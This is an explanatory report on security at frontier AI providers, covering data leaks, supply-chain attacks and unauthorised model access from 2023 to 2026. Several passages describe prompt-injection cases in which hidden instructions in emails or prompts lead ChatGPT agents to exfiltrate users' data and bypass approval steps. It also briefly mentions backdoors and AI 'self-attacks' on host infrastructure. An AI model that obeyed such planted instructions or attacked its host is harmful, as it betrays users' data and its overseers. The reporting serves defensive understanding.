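# Security at frontier AI providers: practices, breaches and tampering

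## What a frontier AI provider has to protect, and from whom

A frontier AI provider trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day and serves them to others, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do. Most people use such a model through a chat window or through another company's program that sends text to it over the internet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines information security as the protection of information and systems from unauthorised "access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction", which covers more than keeping secrets. Copying a model and secretly changing its answers do different kinds of harm, and restricting access to the model file does little to stop someone from rewriting the instructions the model runs on.

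### The assets

A frontier AI provider's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored in a file that runs to terabytes for the largest models. The US research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company's work because of what they cost to produce. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, an expense that a thief who takes the finished weights avoids. To run the model, the thief would still need computing power, which RAND put at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the architecture, meaning the layout of the network into which the numbers fit. A skilled attacker might work out the architecture from the weights.

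Know-how is harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the techniques and design knowledge that make models better, such as a new network design, a way of cleaning data or a cheaper method of serving answers. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, such progress halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Some of the most valuable ideas fit into a few sentences, so an employee can accidentally reveal one at a party.

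A stolen method gives a thief nothing to run immediately, but a thief with chips, data and engineers can apply it to every model they build later. Stolen weights yield only one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had obtained the technique before it was published could have made each of their later models far more usable. A criminal group with rented chips would therefore want the weights, while a well-funded rival laboratory might prefer the method.

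A provider's source code trains, tests and serves its models. It contains much of the company's know-how, and an attacker who reads it can also look for weaknesses. Write access is worse, because an intruder can then change what the company ships. RAND names Google and Microsoft among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. The press reports it cites describe hackers who could alter source code at Google and others who stole source code from Microsoft.

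Training data is less valuable to steal, since companies scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from brokers who also sell to others, but it can still expose people. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes membership inference, in which an attacker who can only send queries to a model tries to determine whether a particular record was in its training set. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. An attacker who can add to the data can attempt data poisoning, planting material to make the trained model misbehave. This may create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

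A provider has to protect its customers' conversations and files, which can include contracts, unreleased code and medical worries. An attacker who reads them can use them for fraud, blackmail or commercial espionage against people and firms that didn't choose the provider's security measures. Credentials (passwords, access keys and the tokens that keep a user logged in) have little value in themselves, but an attacker can use them to reach everything else.

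The last asset is the deployed model's behaviour. An attacker who controls it doesn't need to copy anything to influence what a great many users read, the code they accept and the actions they let the model take for them.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify harms to these assets as losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2017) defines confidentiality as "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure". A thief who copies a weight file violates it. OpenSSF's *CIA Triad* (2024), a glossary entry that takes its wording from NIST, defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and availability as timely and reliable access to it.

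Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an early AI example of lost integrity. Microsoft released it on Twitter in 2016 and let it keep learning from what users wrote. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and the company took it down. In a presentation for NIST, Vassilev describes an integrity violation for AI models as causing incorrect output. By that description, an unauthorised edit to a model's instructions counts as a violation even if the weights don't change.

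A flood of requests that keeps paying customers from reaching a model is an attack on availability. NIST also classifies poisoning that lowers a model's overall accuracy as an availability attack. After such poisoning, the servers still respond, but the answers are too poor to rely on.

Most of the detailed work on frontier providers concerns confidentiality. Both RAND studies cover only that, and RAND left data poisoning out of its 2024 catalogue of 38 ways to attack model weights because poisoning seldom helps an attacker steal them. A provider could therefore rate highly on RAND's scale for protecting weights, which runs from SL1 to SL5, and still have loose control over who may edit the instructions of a model that millions of people use.

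### Breach, theft, leak and tampering

A breach is access to data or systems by someone not entitled to it, whether or not that person takes anything. Theft means moving a copy out, which specialists call exfiltration. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also count it as theft when an employee with legitimate access passes material to an outsider. An accidental leak happens without an attacker, for example when someone publishes the wrong file or a faulty program shows one customer's data to another. Tampering is an unauthorised change to a model, its instructions, its training data or the software around it, and whoever makes the change may never see any secret information.

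One intrusion can involve several of these, but each requires a different response. After a leak, the provider closes the hole and warns the people affected. After a theft, it has to assume that the stolen copy will always exist. After tampering, it looks for the last clean version to restore, which works only if it kept one and can tell that it is clean.

Incident counts also depend on the terms used. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of the time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly, and pointed to press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Both statements can be true if a leak does not count as a theft.

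### The path of one request

Suppose a lawyer logs in to an AI assistant, uploads a contract the other side drafted, and asks it to email a summary to a colleague. The request passes through at least six places, and at each one someone could read it or change the result.

| Place | What happens there | Who could read | Who could alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account login | The service checks who the user is | Anyone with the lawyer's password or login token sees past conversations | The same person can send requests in the lawyer's name |
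| System prompt | The service puts the provider's standing instructions ahead of the user's words | An intruder learns how the provider steers the model | One edit changes the answers to every user who gets that prompt |
| Model server | Machines that hold the weights turn the text into an answer | Anyone who controls the machine can reach the request and the weights | An intruder can swap in a changed model or changed software |
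| Connected tools | The model opens files, searches the web or sends the email | The tool's operator sees what the model sends | A file or web page can carry instructions that the model then follows |
| Logs | The service stores requests and answers, for instance to trace faults and abuse | Staff or intruders with access to the store | An intruder can delete the traces of an attack |
| Outside suppliers | Other firms host machines, handle data or supply code | The supplier's staff, and anyone who breaks into the supplier | A corrupted update carries an attacker's code into the provider's systems |

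Encrypting the connection between the lawyer and the service protects the text from outsiders on the network, but not inside the service, where the model needs readable text. One proposed remedy is confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield data and weights during processing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks it fourth in importance among the measures it collected from more than 20 experts. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, though the services listed do not include this kind of hardware.

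The connected tools make the lawyer's request riskier than a plain question. In an attack called prompt injection, the other side could hide a line in the contract that tells any AI reader to forward the client's other files, and the model may treat the line as an instruction. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), written testimony to a US House subcommittee, uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The lawyer's assistant has all three. Meserole suggests that no single agent should combine them in higher-risk uses, though he concedes that this makes agents less useful. He also distinguishes the model and the software directly around it, which fail in ways that are hard to predict, from the agent's tools and environment, where engineers can set fixed limits. For example,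 a rule that blocks outgoing email to unknown addresses works even if the model follows the hidden line.

Attackers can also reach a provider through its suppliers. AI companies build on a great deal of open-source code that they did not write, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts rated attacks through software suppliers, including corrupted open-source components, as feasible for attackers at every skill level.

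### The attackers

RAND sorts attackers into classes by the resources behind an operation. The bottom two classes are opportunists. The weakest is roughly one person with some training, a few days and up to $1,000. It also includes more experienced hackers who try the same attack on everyone. The second-weakest is a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000.

The next class of attacker is criminal groups with about ten experienced people, several months and up to $1 million. RAND puts insiders in the same class. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate but already has access, and RAND judged that a robust defence against either requires a similar investment. Participants in the workshop behind the 2026 RAND study worried most about human routes, including bribery, extortion, planted job candidates and careless talk.

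Rival firms can use the same routes, and RAND counts industrial espionage in this class too. They can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in or obtaining its weights, by training their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, warns that the copy gains these abilities without the original's safeguards. The forum's members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which have a commercial reason to stress the danger of being copied.

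States have far more resources than other attackers. RAND describes a standard operation by a leading cyber power as one with 100 specialists, a year to work and a budget of up to $10 million, along with legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. It estimates that the top countries can each carry out more than 100 of these a year. A top-priority operation may involve 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion. The public record probably understates this threat, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Companies also have to prepare without the classified intelligence that governments hold.

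By 2026 security researchers were adding AI agents, models that use tools to carry out a series of actions, to the list of threats. Some agents work for human attackers. Meserole reports that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used agents across all stages of a cyberattack, and that fairly unskilled criminals have profited from AI-written ransomware. Other agents are the provider's own. Gekker and colleagues call for research on "self-attacks", in which an AI system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it. In a milder case that involves no attack, a coding assistant with broad access to a company's files may show an employee material that the company meant to withhold. RAND's classes fit agents badly because they measure an operation in people and months, whereas an agent inside the provider's network has an insider's access and can work continuously without a salary.

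Much of the danger comes from less elaborate attacks. The experts in the 2026 study thought that even the weakest class of attacker could succeed through exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, former employees or simple deception. These are the judgements of a small group, not counts of incidents. The study's scoring method, taken from RAND's 2024 work, also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic defences, and a frontier provider should be better defended than that.

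### What sets these companies apart

Like other software companies, frontier AI providers guard code, passwords and customer data, but they also have to protect their models' weights. Stolen weights work as soon as somebody loads them onto suitable machines, whereas a thief who takes an online shop's source code still has to find goods, staff and customers. The thief only needs to copy the weights, so the owner may not notice. Their size helps the defender somewhat, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to spot than a short document. But customers expect the model to be online at all hours, which limits how far a provider can isolate the machines that hold it.

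The owner also cannot get a stolen copy of the weights back. Bengio and colleagues explain why using the example of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose. A hosting site can delete the file, but people who have already downloaded it can keep and share it, and the developer cannot make them install a correction. The same would be true of a stolen file, except that its owner might not know who has it.

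Providers run filters on their own servers that check requests and answers, and they can watch accounts for signs of abuse. A thief who takes only the model's weights avoids both safeguards. The stolen model would still have its training to refuse certain requests, but further training on harmful examples can remove that safeguard.

A theft matters more the further the stolen model is ahead of those anyone can legally download. Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, so a thief's advantage may not last long. In the meantime, the thief could use the most capable models without supervision. Much of the harm could fall on people who had no dealings with the provider, which complicates the economic case for security.

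## Customer data: ChatGPT's leak of March 2023 and the exposures since

On Monday 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. The leak involved no attacker. OpenAI took the service offline, discovered that payment details might also have reached the wrong people, and published a technical account later that week.

### How one user came to see another's data

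OpenAI traced the leak to redis-py, an open-source library that connects Python programs to Redis, a fast data store. ChatGPT's servers cached copies of user information in Redis so that they didn't have to query the main database for every request.

The servers shared a pool of connections to this cache. For each request, a server took a connection from the pool, put a query in one queue, collected the answer from another and returned the connection. If a request was cancelled after the server had sent the query but before it had collected the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it.

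Usually the mix-up produced an error. But sometimes the leftover answer matched the expected data type, so the server treated it as valid and showed it to the wrong user. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused a spike in cancelled requests, which made this rare fault much more frequent.

Besides the titles, the first message of a new conversation may have appeared in someone else's history if both people were active at about the same time. OpenAI estimated that the fault might also have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the paying ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These details were names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. To see them, another subscriber had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit the subscription page during those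 hours, so OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached anyone else. It could not rule out a few earlier cases, though it had confirmed none. It gave no estimate of how many users' chat titles were exposed.

OpenAI sent a patch to the library's maintainers and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. The check matters more in the long run because it can also catch other faults that deliver data to the wrong person. OpenAI then compared several data sources to identify the affected subscribers and wrote to them.

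### Italy's ban and the annulled fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, learned of the leak from the press. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its inquiry soon extended beyond the leak to whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training models on personal data, whether it had told people about this, and how it kept out children under 13. On 30 March 2023 the Garante issued an emergency order barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended access there, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on advertising and marketing technology.

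On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban, subject to nine conditions covering privacy notices, ways to object or have data corrected, the legal basis for training, age checks and a public information campaign. None required a change to ChatGPT's security. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven, and Italian users regained access.

On 20 December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, about 1.58% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described it as the first fine for generative AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Garante set €9 million for the failings over legal basis, transparency and age checks, and added €5.68 million because OpenAI had not carried out the information campaign as ordered.

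Only €320,000 of the fine, about 2%, related to the leak, and it was for failing to report the leak to the Garante. The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to notify the competent authority of a breach that may put people at risk. OpenAI had notified the Irish authority on 23 March 2023, while it was setting up a subsidiary in Ireland, and said it had assumed that the Irish authority would share the report. But the subsidiary did not exist until the next day, so the Garante held that the Irish authority was not yet competent. The Garante still rated the seriousness of the violation as low, because the leak had potentially affected 440 people in Italy, the payment details were ordinary personal data, and OpenAI had fixed the fault quickly.

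OpenAI appealed. In March 2025 the court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. The judge ruled that the Garante had no power to decide the case by November 2024, because the Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads cross-border cases. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

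The dispute was about what happens when a company gains such an establishment halfway through a case. The Garante argued that the case moves only if the infringement is still going on. It had sent Ireland one allegation, about inaccurate statements ChatGPT makes about people, because it considered that problem unresolved. The judge relied instead on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. She read this to mean that any case without a final decision has to move, because otherwise a court would have to investigate the infringement before it could establish who was allowed to judge it.

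*Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal analysis of the ruling, challenges this result. OpenAI's conduct at the launch predates its Irish establishment, so the Irish authority may have no power to punish it either. In that case, the ruling removed one regulator without replacing it. The judge assumed that the Irish authority could continue the case, and noted that other European authorities had already sent it their files on OpenAI. But sending a file does not settle whether the recipient has the power to impose a fine, and the analysis suggests that the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

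### An open database and a deceived supplier

In January 2025 the cloud-security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone could reach over the internet without a password. Whoever connected had full control over database operations. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly secured it.

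Wiz's researchers found the database "within minutes" of starting to look, Fortune (2025) reported. CPO Magazine noted that a routine scan of DeepSeek's public web addresses was enough to find it. Others may well have found it first, although there was no clear sign of abuse. An intruder could have read the chats, which were stored as plain text, and tried the keys on DeepSeek's other systems.

OpenAI's next exposure came through Mixpanel, an analytics company that helped it study how developers used the website for its API, the interface through which other companies' programs send requests to its models. Attackers got into some of Mixpanel's systems with a deceptive text message (SMS phishing), according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025). Mixpanel detected the intrusion on 8 November 2025, and OpenAI told the public on 26 November.

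The attackers obtained account information and limited analytics data about some of OpenAI's users, but no chats, API requests, passwords, keys or payment details, according to OpenAI's original statement, which the news and analysis site OODA Loop reproduced. The statement also said, wrongly, that ChatGPT users were unaffected. OpenAI corrected this on 19 December in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), adding that the incident had affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the developer website. According to OpenAI, these users had received their notices at the same time as the other affected users, so the error misinformed the public more than the people affected.

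The two cases differ most in the data an attacker could take. DeepSeek's logs contained conversations. Mixpanel was harder to get into, since an attacker had to deceive somebody first, but OpenAI had never sent it any conversations. The Mixpanel data could still help a criminal write a convincing fake message to a developer whose account holds valuable keys.

### Flaws that researchers demonstrated

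In September 2025 the security firm Radware described a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that gathers and summarises material. If a user had connected a Gmail account, an email with hidden instructions could make the agent send personal information from the mailbox to an outside address. The user did not have to click on anything. Because the agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, security software on the user's network could not detect it. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published its findings.

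Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) shows how data could leak from the isolated computer on which ChatGPT runs code and analyses uploaded files. OpenAI had blocked this computer's direct access to the internet, but it could still send DNS requests, which look up the numerical address for a website's name, and these requests could carry data out. A single malicious prompt in an ordinary conversation could set up such a channel and leak the user's messages and files. A customised version of ChatGPT could do the same if its maker had designed it to.

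ChatGPT was supposed to ask users for permission before it sent their data to an outside service, and to show them what it would send. Security MEA's *ChatGPT Data‑Leak Flaw Forces Rethink of AI Vendor Security* explains that the hidden channel bypassed this approval step. OpenAI completed a fix on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before Check Point published. OpenAI told the researchers that it had already found the underlying problem itself, according to Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026).

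Headlines about such findings can read like reports of a leak. In March 2023, people saw other people's data, whereas Radware and Check Point showed only that an attacker could have obtained data. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used Check Point's flaw maliciously. This doesn't prove that nobody did, since the channel was designed to go unnoticed, but neither case belongs in a count of people harmed. DeepSeek's database is harder to classify because the data was publicly accessible and Wiz reached it, but nobody has shown that a criminal did.

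On 8 September 2026, after the February fix, Check Point Research published another finding, a covert channel between separate ChatGPT accounts.

### Why chats are more sensitive than account data

A bank can replace a card number within days, but a person who has told a chatbot about a symptom or a failing marriage cannot take that back once a stranger has read it. OffSeq's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* reproduces a passage in which Check Point's researchers list what people discuss with AI assistants or upload to them: symptoms, taxes and debts, contracts, laboratory results and identity documents.

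Sensitive information is also hard to locate in chats. An online shop knows which database field contains card numbers and can give it extra protection. In a chat, a password may appear in the middle of a question about a faulty program, and a request for help with a letter may describe the illness of a colleague who has never used the service. Even a chat's title can reveal something private, since it summarizes the conversation. The Garante gave the 2023 leak a low rating partly because the exposed payment details were ordinary. That rating would have been harder to justify if thousands of full conversations had reached strangers.

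OpenAI told the Garante that it warned users not to put sensitive information into their questions. The advice is sensible but not always practical, because a lawyer who wants a contract reviewed has to give the assistant the contract.

### What limits the damage

Deleting data is the most dependable protection, because deleted data can't be stolen. DeepSeek's logs, which had no password protection, began on 6 January 2025, and Wiz published its findings before the end of that month, so an intruder could have read less than four weeks of conversations. If DeepSeek had automatically deleted logs after seven days, an intruder could have read only about a quarter of that period.

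The Italian case led to a stricter arrangement. OpenAI hired Yoti to check users' ages there, either by estimating age from a selfie or by reading it from an identity document. Yoti told OpenAI only whether the user had passed, along with a session number. It deleted the selfie immediately and the document data at the end of the session, or after 25 hours if the user never finished. OpenAI therefore held no passports from these checks that an intruder could steal, and Yoti held about a day's worth at most.

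Short retention has drawbacks, because many users want to return to old conversations and a provider needs records to investigate faults and abuse. After the 2023 leak, OpenAI went through its logs to check that messages were available only to the right users. A provider can ease this conflict by deleting the data early but keeping records of who accessed it for longer. It also has to track copies. OpenAI could use people's chats to train its models unless they opted out, and a conversation selected for training exists in a second place that needs the same protection.

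Separating customers' data limits how much a single fault can expose. In the March 2023 leak, requests from different users shared the same connections, and no final check confirmed that each answer had reached the right person. A business customer whose data is stored separately, with its own access rules, is less exposed to this kind of mix-up, but separate systems cost more to run.

Encryption would have helped in only some of these cases. If DeepSeek had encrypted the chats in its logs and kept the key elsewhere, a stranger who opened the database would have been unable to read them. Encrypting the stored data would not have prevented the ChatGPT leak, because OpenAI's servers retrieved the data and delivered it in readable form to the wrong user. Encryption also does not stop an agent that has permission to read a mailbox from passing on what it finds.

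A user's exposure also depends on how many services they connect. Radware's attack required a link to Gmail, so it could not take email from users who had never made that link. Exposure through suppliers depends on how much data the provider sends them. The Mixpanel breach was fairly small because OpenAI had sent Mixpanel analytics but no chats. It might have been smaller still if OpenAI had sent a random number for each user instead of account information, though the statistics would have been somewhat less useful.

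### What the exposures cost the providers

Only the leak of March 2023 visibly led to a provider losing access to a market. OpenAI lost ChatGPT's 1.8 million monthly users in Italy for about four weeks. Even this loss is weak evidence of the consequences of poor security for a provider. The leak prompted the regulator to act, but the regulator's conditions for ChatGPT's return concerned privacy and age checks.

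After the annulment, OpenAI owed none of the €15 million fine, although it had paid for lawyers and a guarantee. The company had called the fine excessive and far above its Italian revenue at the time, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* (2026). If the fine had stood, the part for the leak would have been about 0.03% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover. Fines are also rare. Between 2018 and 2023, 1.3% of GDPR cases ended in one, according to European Data Protection Board figures cited by PPC Land.

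None of the later events had a demonstrable effect on the provider's sales. *Establish, Then Escape?* reports that a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, but does not link their inquiries to the open database. In the Mixpanel case, the supplier visibly lost business, because OpenAI stopped using it. No public figures show users leaving ChatGPT after the 2023 leak or after the researchers' reports. ChatGPT and DeepSeek were both growing quickly when their exposures occurred, which would have hidden a modest number of departures. Lost business contracts are even harder to see from outside, because a company that chooses another provider after reading about a flaw has no reason to announce it.

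## Leaks in spring 2026: Mercor, Claude Code and access to Claude Mythos

The Mixpanel breach stayed small because OpenAI had shared little data with that supplier. In spring 2026, attackers breached Mercor, a San Francisco company that produces training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and held far more information about its customers. They used a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or a supplier that it trusts. Within weeks, a group of outsiders reportedly used information from the Mercor breach to find Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because of its hacking abilities. Meanwhile, Anthropic had twice exposed some of its own material without being attacked.

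### How attackers poisoned LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects programs to many providers' AI services, so the machines that run it tend to hold valuable access keys. Developers install it from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

The attackers, a group known as TeamPCP, first corrupted Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. LiteLLM ran Trivy in the automated system that tests and publishes its new versions. LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Jaff, wrote in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that the system did not specify a fixed version of Trivy, so it picked up the corrupted one. They added that all the system's steps shared one environment, which also held the long-lived credentials for publishing releases. Trivy could therefore read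 these credentials, although it did not need them to look for flaws.

On 24 March 2026, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used the credentials to publish a poisoned version of LiteLLM, and 13 minutes later they published a second. The added code collected passwords and keys from the machines it reached and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the attackers uploaded both versions straight to PyPI. Inspecting the library's public source code would therefore not have revealed the attack.

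The second version had a fault that made it keep starting copies of itself. This crashed a machine at the company FutureSearch, which is how researchers there discovered the attack, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. About an hour later, the attackers flooded the public discussion of the problem with spam and used hijacked maintainer accounts to mark it as closed.

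LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes, a figure many press reports repeat. PyPI, which distributed the files, measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from the first upload until it blocked the package. The longer figure fits the other evidence better. FutureSearch discovered the attack 69 minutes after the first upload, and PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the poisoned versions. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would have produced at most about 68,000 poisoned downloads.

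The number of victims is smaller than the number of downloads, because one company's automated systems can download the same package many times. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) also reports 434,000 affected software pipelines, but it is an AI-generated summary that the OECD does not present as its official view.

### What Mercor lost

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce and judge training material for AI companies. Investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025. Mercor confirmed the attack on 31 March, according to *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026), a notice from Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe, a law firm seeking clients. The company called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected and said that outside investigators were at work, Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with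 companies including OpenAI* (2026).

An extortion group called Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan found it unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the material. Security researchers thought TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$, so TeamPCP may have passed on stolen credentials.

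The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) uses court filings and the hackers' claims to break the stolen data down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. It adds that the data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. The article presents the four-terabyte total as Mercor's own finding, but two days later TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reported that Mercor had not validated the gang's figure or confirmed the full scope of the exposure.

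For the AI companies, the most sensitive material was their training methods. Wired reported that the breach may have exposed how Mercor's customers select, label and train on data. Instructions to contractors for grading answers, for example, reveal what a company wants its next model to do better. Because Mercor worked for several rivals at once, a single break-in could expose all their methods.

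Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI kept its projects running but investigated whether its training data had leaked. Google was reportedly assessing the breach, and Anthropic had made no public comment by early April. Mercor depends on a few large, well-informed customers, who can reconsider the relationship without having to show that they lost anything and can react to a breach much faster than millions of chatbot users can.

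The first class action followed on 1 April, the day after Mercor confirmed the breach. By 23 April there were at least seven, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. They also accuse Mercor of monitoring contractors' computers, sharing the results with clients and training clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor said it strongly disputed these "speculative claims", which no court had tested at that stage.

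Some accounts, including the complaint of 1 April, date the LiteLLM attack to 27 March. According to Datadog Security Labs, the same campaign reached another package, Telnyx, on that date.

### Anthropic's own accidental exposures

Fortune learned of Mythos before Anthropic announced it, because details of the model were in a publicly accessible database (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, 2026). The material included drafts that Anthropic had not meant to publish yet. Anthropic blamed human error in configuring its website's content management system, and closed the public access.

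At the end of March, Anthropic accidentally published nearly 2,000 source files of Claude Code, its programming assistant. It attributed the leak to human error in packaging a release, said the files contained no customer data or credentials, and promised measures to prevent a repeat.

The Claude Code files contained the software around the model but not its weights. They could still help a competitor see how Anthropic guides a model through long programming tasks. As with downloaded weights, Anthropic could not recall the copies people had already made.

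Both mistakes happened when a company was publishing something on purpose. A firm that often releases software and announcements needs a check at that step, such as a program that blocks any release containing a type of file that should stay internal. Such a check costs little compared with protection against a skilled intruder, but it would not have prevented the next incident.

### How outsiders reached Mythos

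On 7 April, Anthropic announced that about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, would get to use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their software before a wider release. The model had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and Mozilla used a preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Restricting access was a safety measure, because an attacker could use the same ability to find flaws that nobody had repaired yet.

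The limits on access to Claude Mythos apparently failed on the day the model was announced. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, described a handful of people in a private online forum who had used the model regularly since the announcement. The report relied on one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal, and on documentation that Bloomberg's journalists saw.

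The forum was a channel on the chat service Discord whose members hunt for information about unreleased models, partly by using bots to search websites such as GitHub, where developers share code, for details that AI companies have left exposed. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had access through that job. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the group then guessed the model's online location based on the format Anthropic had used for other models. The source said that the Mercor breach had revealed such details.

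Bloomberg reported that the group did not use Mythos for cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the members kept to simple jobs, such as building websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them.

Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence of access beyond that environment or of any effect on its own systems. In these statements, from the first days of the inquiry, Anthropic gave no findings and did not confirm the guessed address, the link to Mercor or the length of the access, all of which depend on Bloomberg's source.

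Nobody reported that the group had copied the weights of Mythos, so the episode was a breach rather than a theft, although some headlines called it a leak of the model. The group's members could send requests to Mythos on machines that others controlled, and Anthropic could end that access by closing the account or the route.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the access "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the selected companies probably had access to the model. He also concluded that if a random group on Discord could get in, China must have done so already. He offered no evidence for this, and one member of the Discord group already had a contractor's access, which an outside hacker would lack. A state might get such access by bribing or planting an employee, which is among the routes that worried the experts in RAND's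 study of stolen know-how.

Tom's Hardware links the LiteLLM attack to Mercor, and Mercor to Anthropic. Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it, but the link from Mercor to Anthropic depends on a single unnamed person. Even if that person is right, the group may not have needed the Mercor data, since it was already collecting similar clues from public websites. It would probably have had more trouble replacing the contractor's access.

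### Suppliers that the provider does not run

A frontier provider can choose its suppliers and put security requirements in their contracts, but those suppliers have suppliers of their own. OpenAI and Meta chose Mercor, Mercor used LiteLLM, and LiteLLM relied on Trivy. A mistake in Trivy's defences could therefore put Meta's training methods at risk even if Meta's own systems worked perfectly. Meta had little chance of spotting the problem, because it would have had to examine the tools used to build LiteLLM.

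Attackers can also reach a provider's customers through its software. In May 2026, they published a poisoned version of the Python package that the French AI company Mistral offers to its customers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on the Mistral attack reports that it was one of more than 170 packages in a single campaign. Customers had a reason to trust the package because it carried Mistral's name.

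In October, a security start-up called Cathedral tried to break into Anthropic as part of the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Its researchers failed for several days and then set AI agents to work, which found a way in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary data and internal messages. Anthropic said they had not reached source code or model weights.

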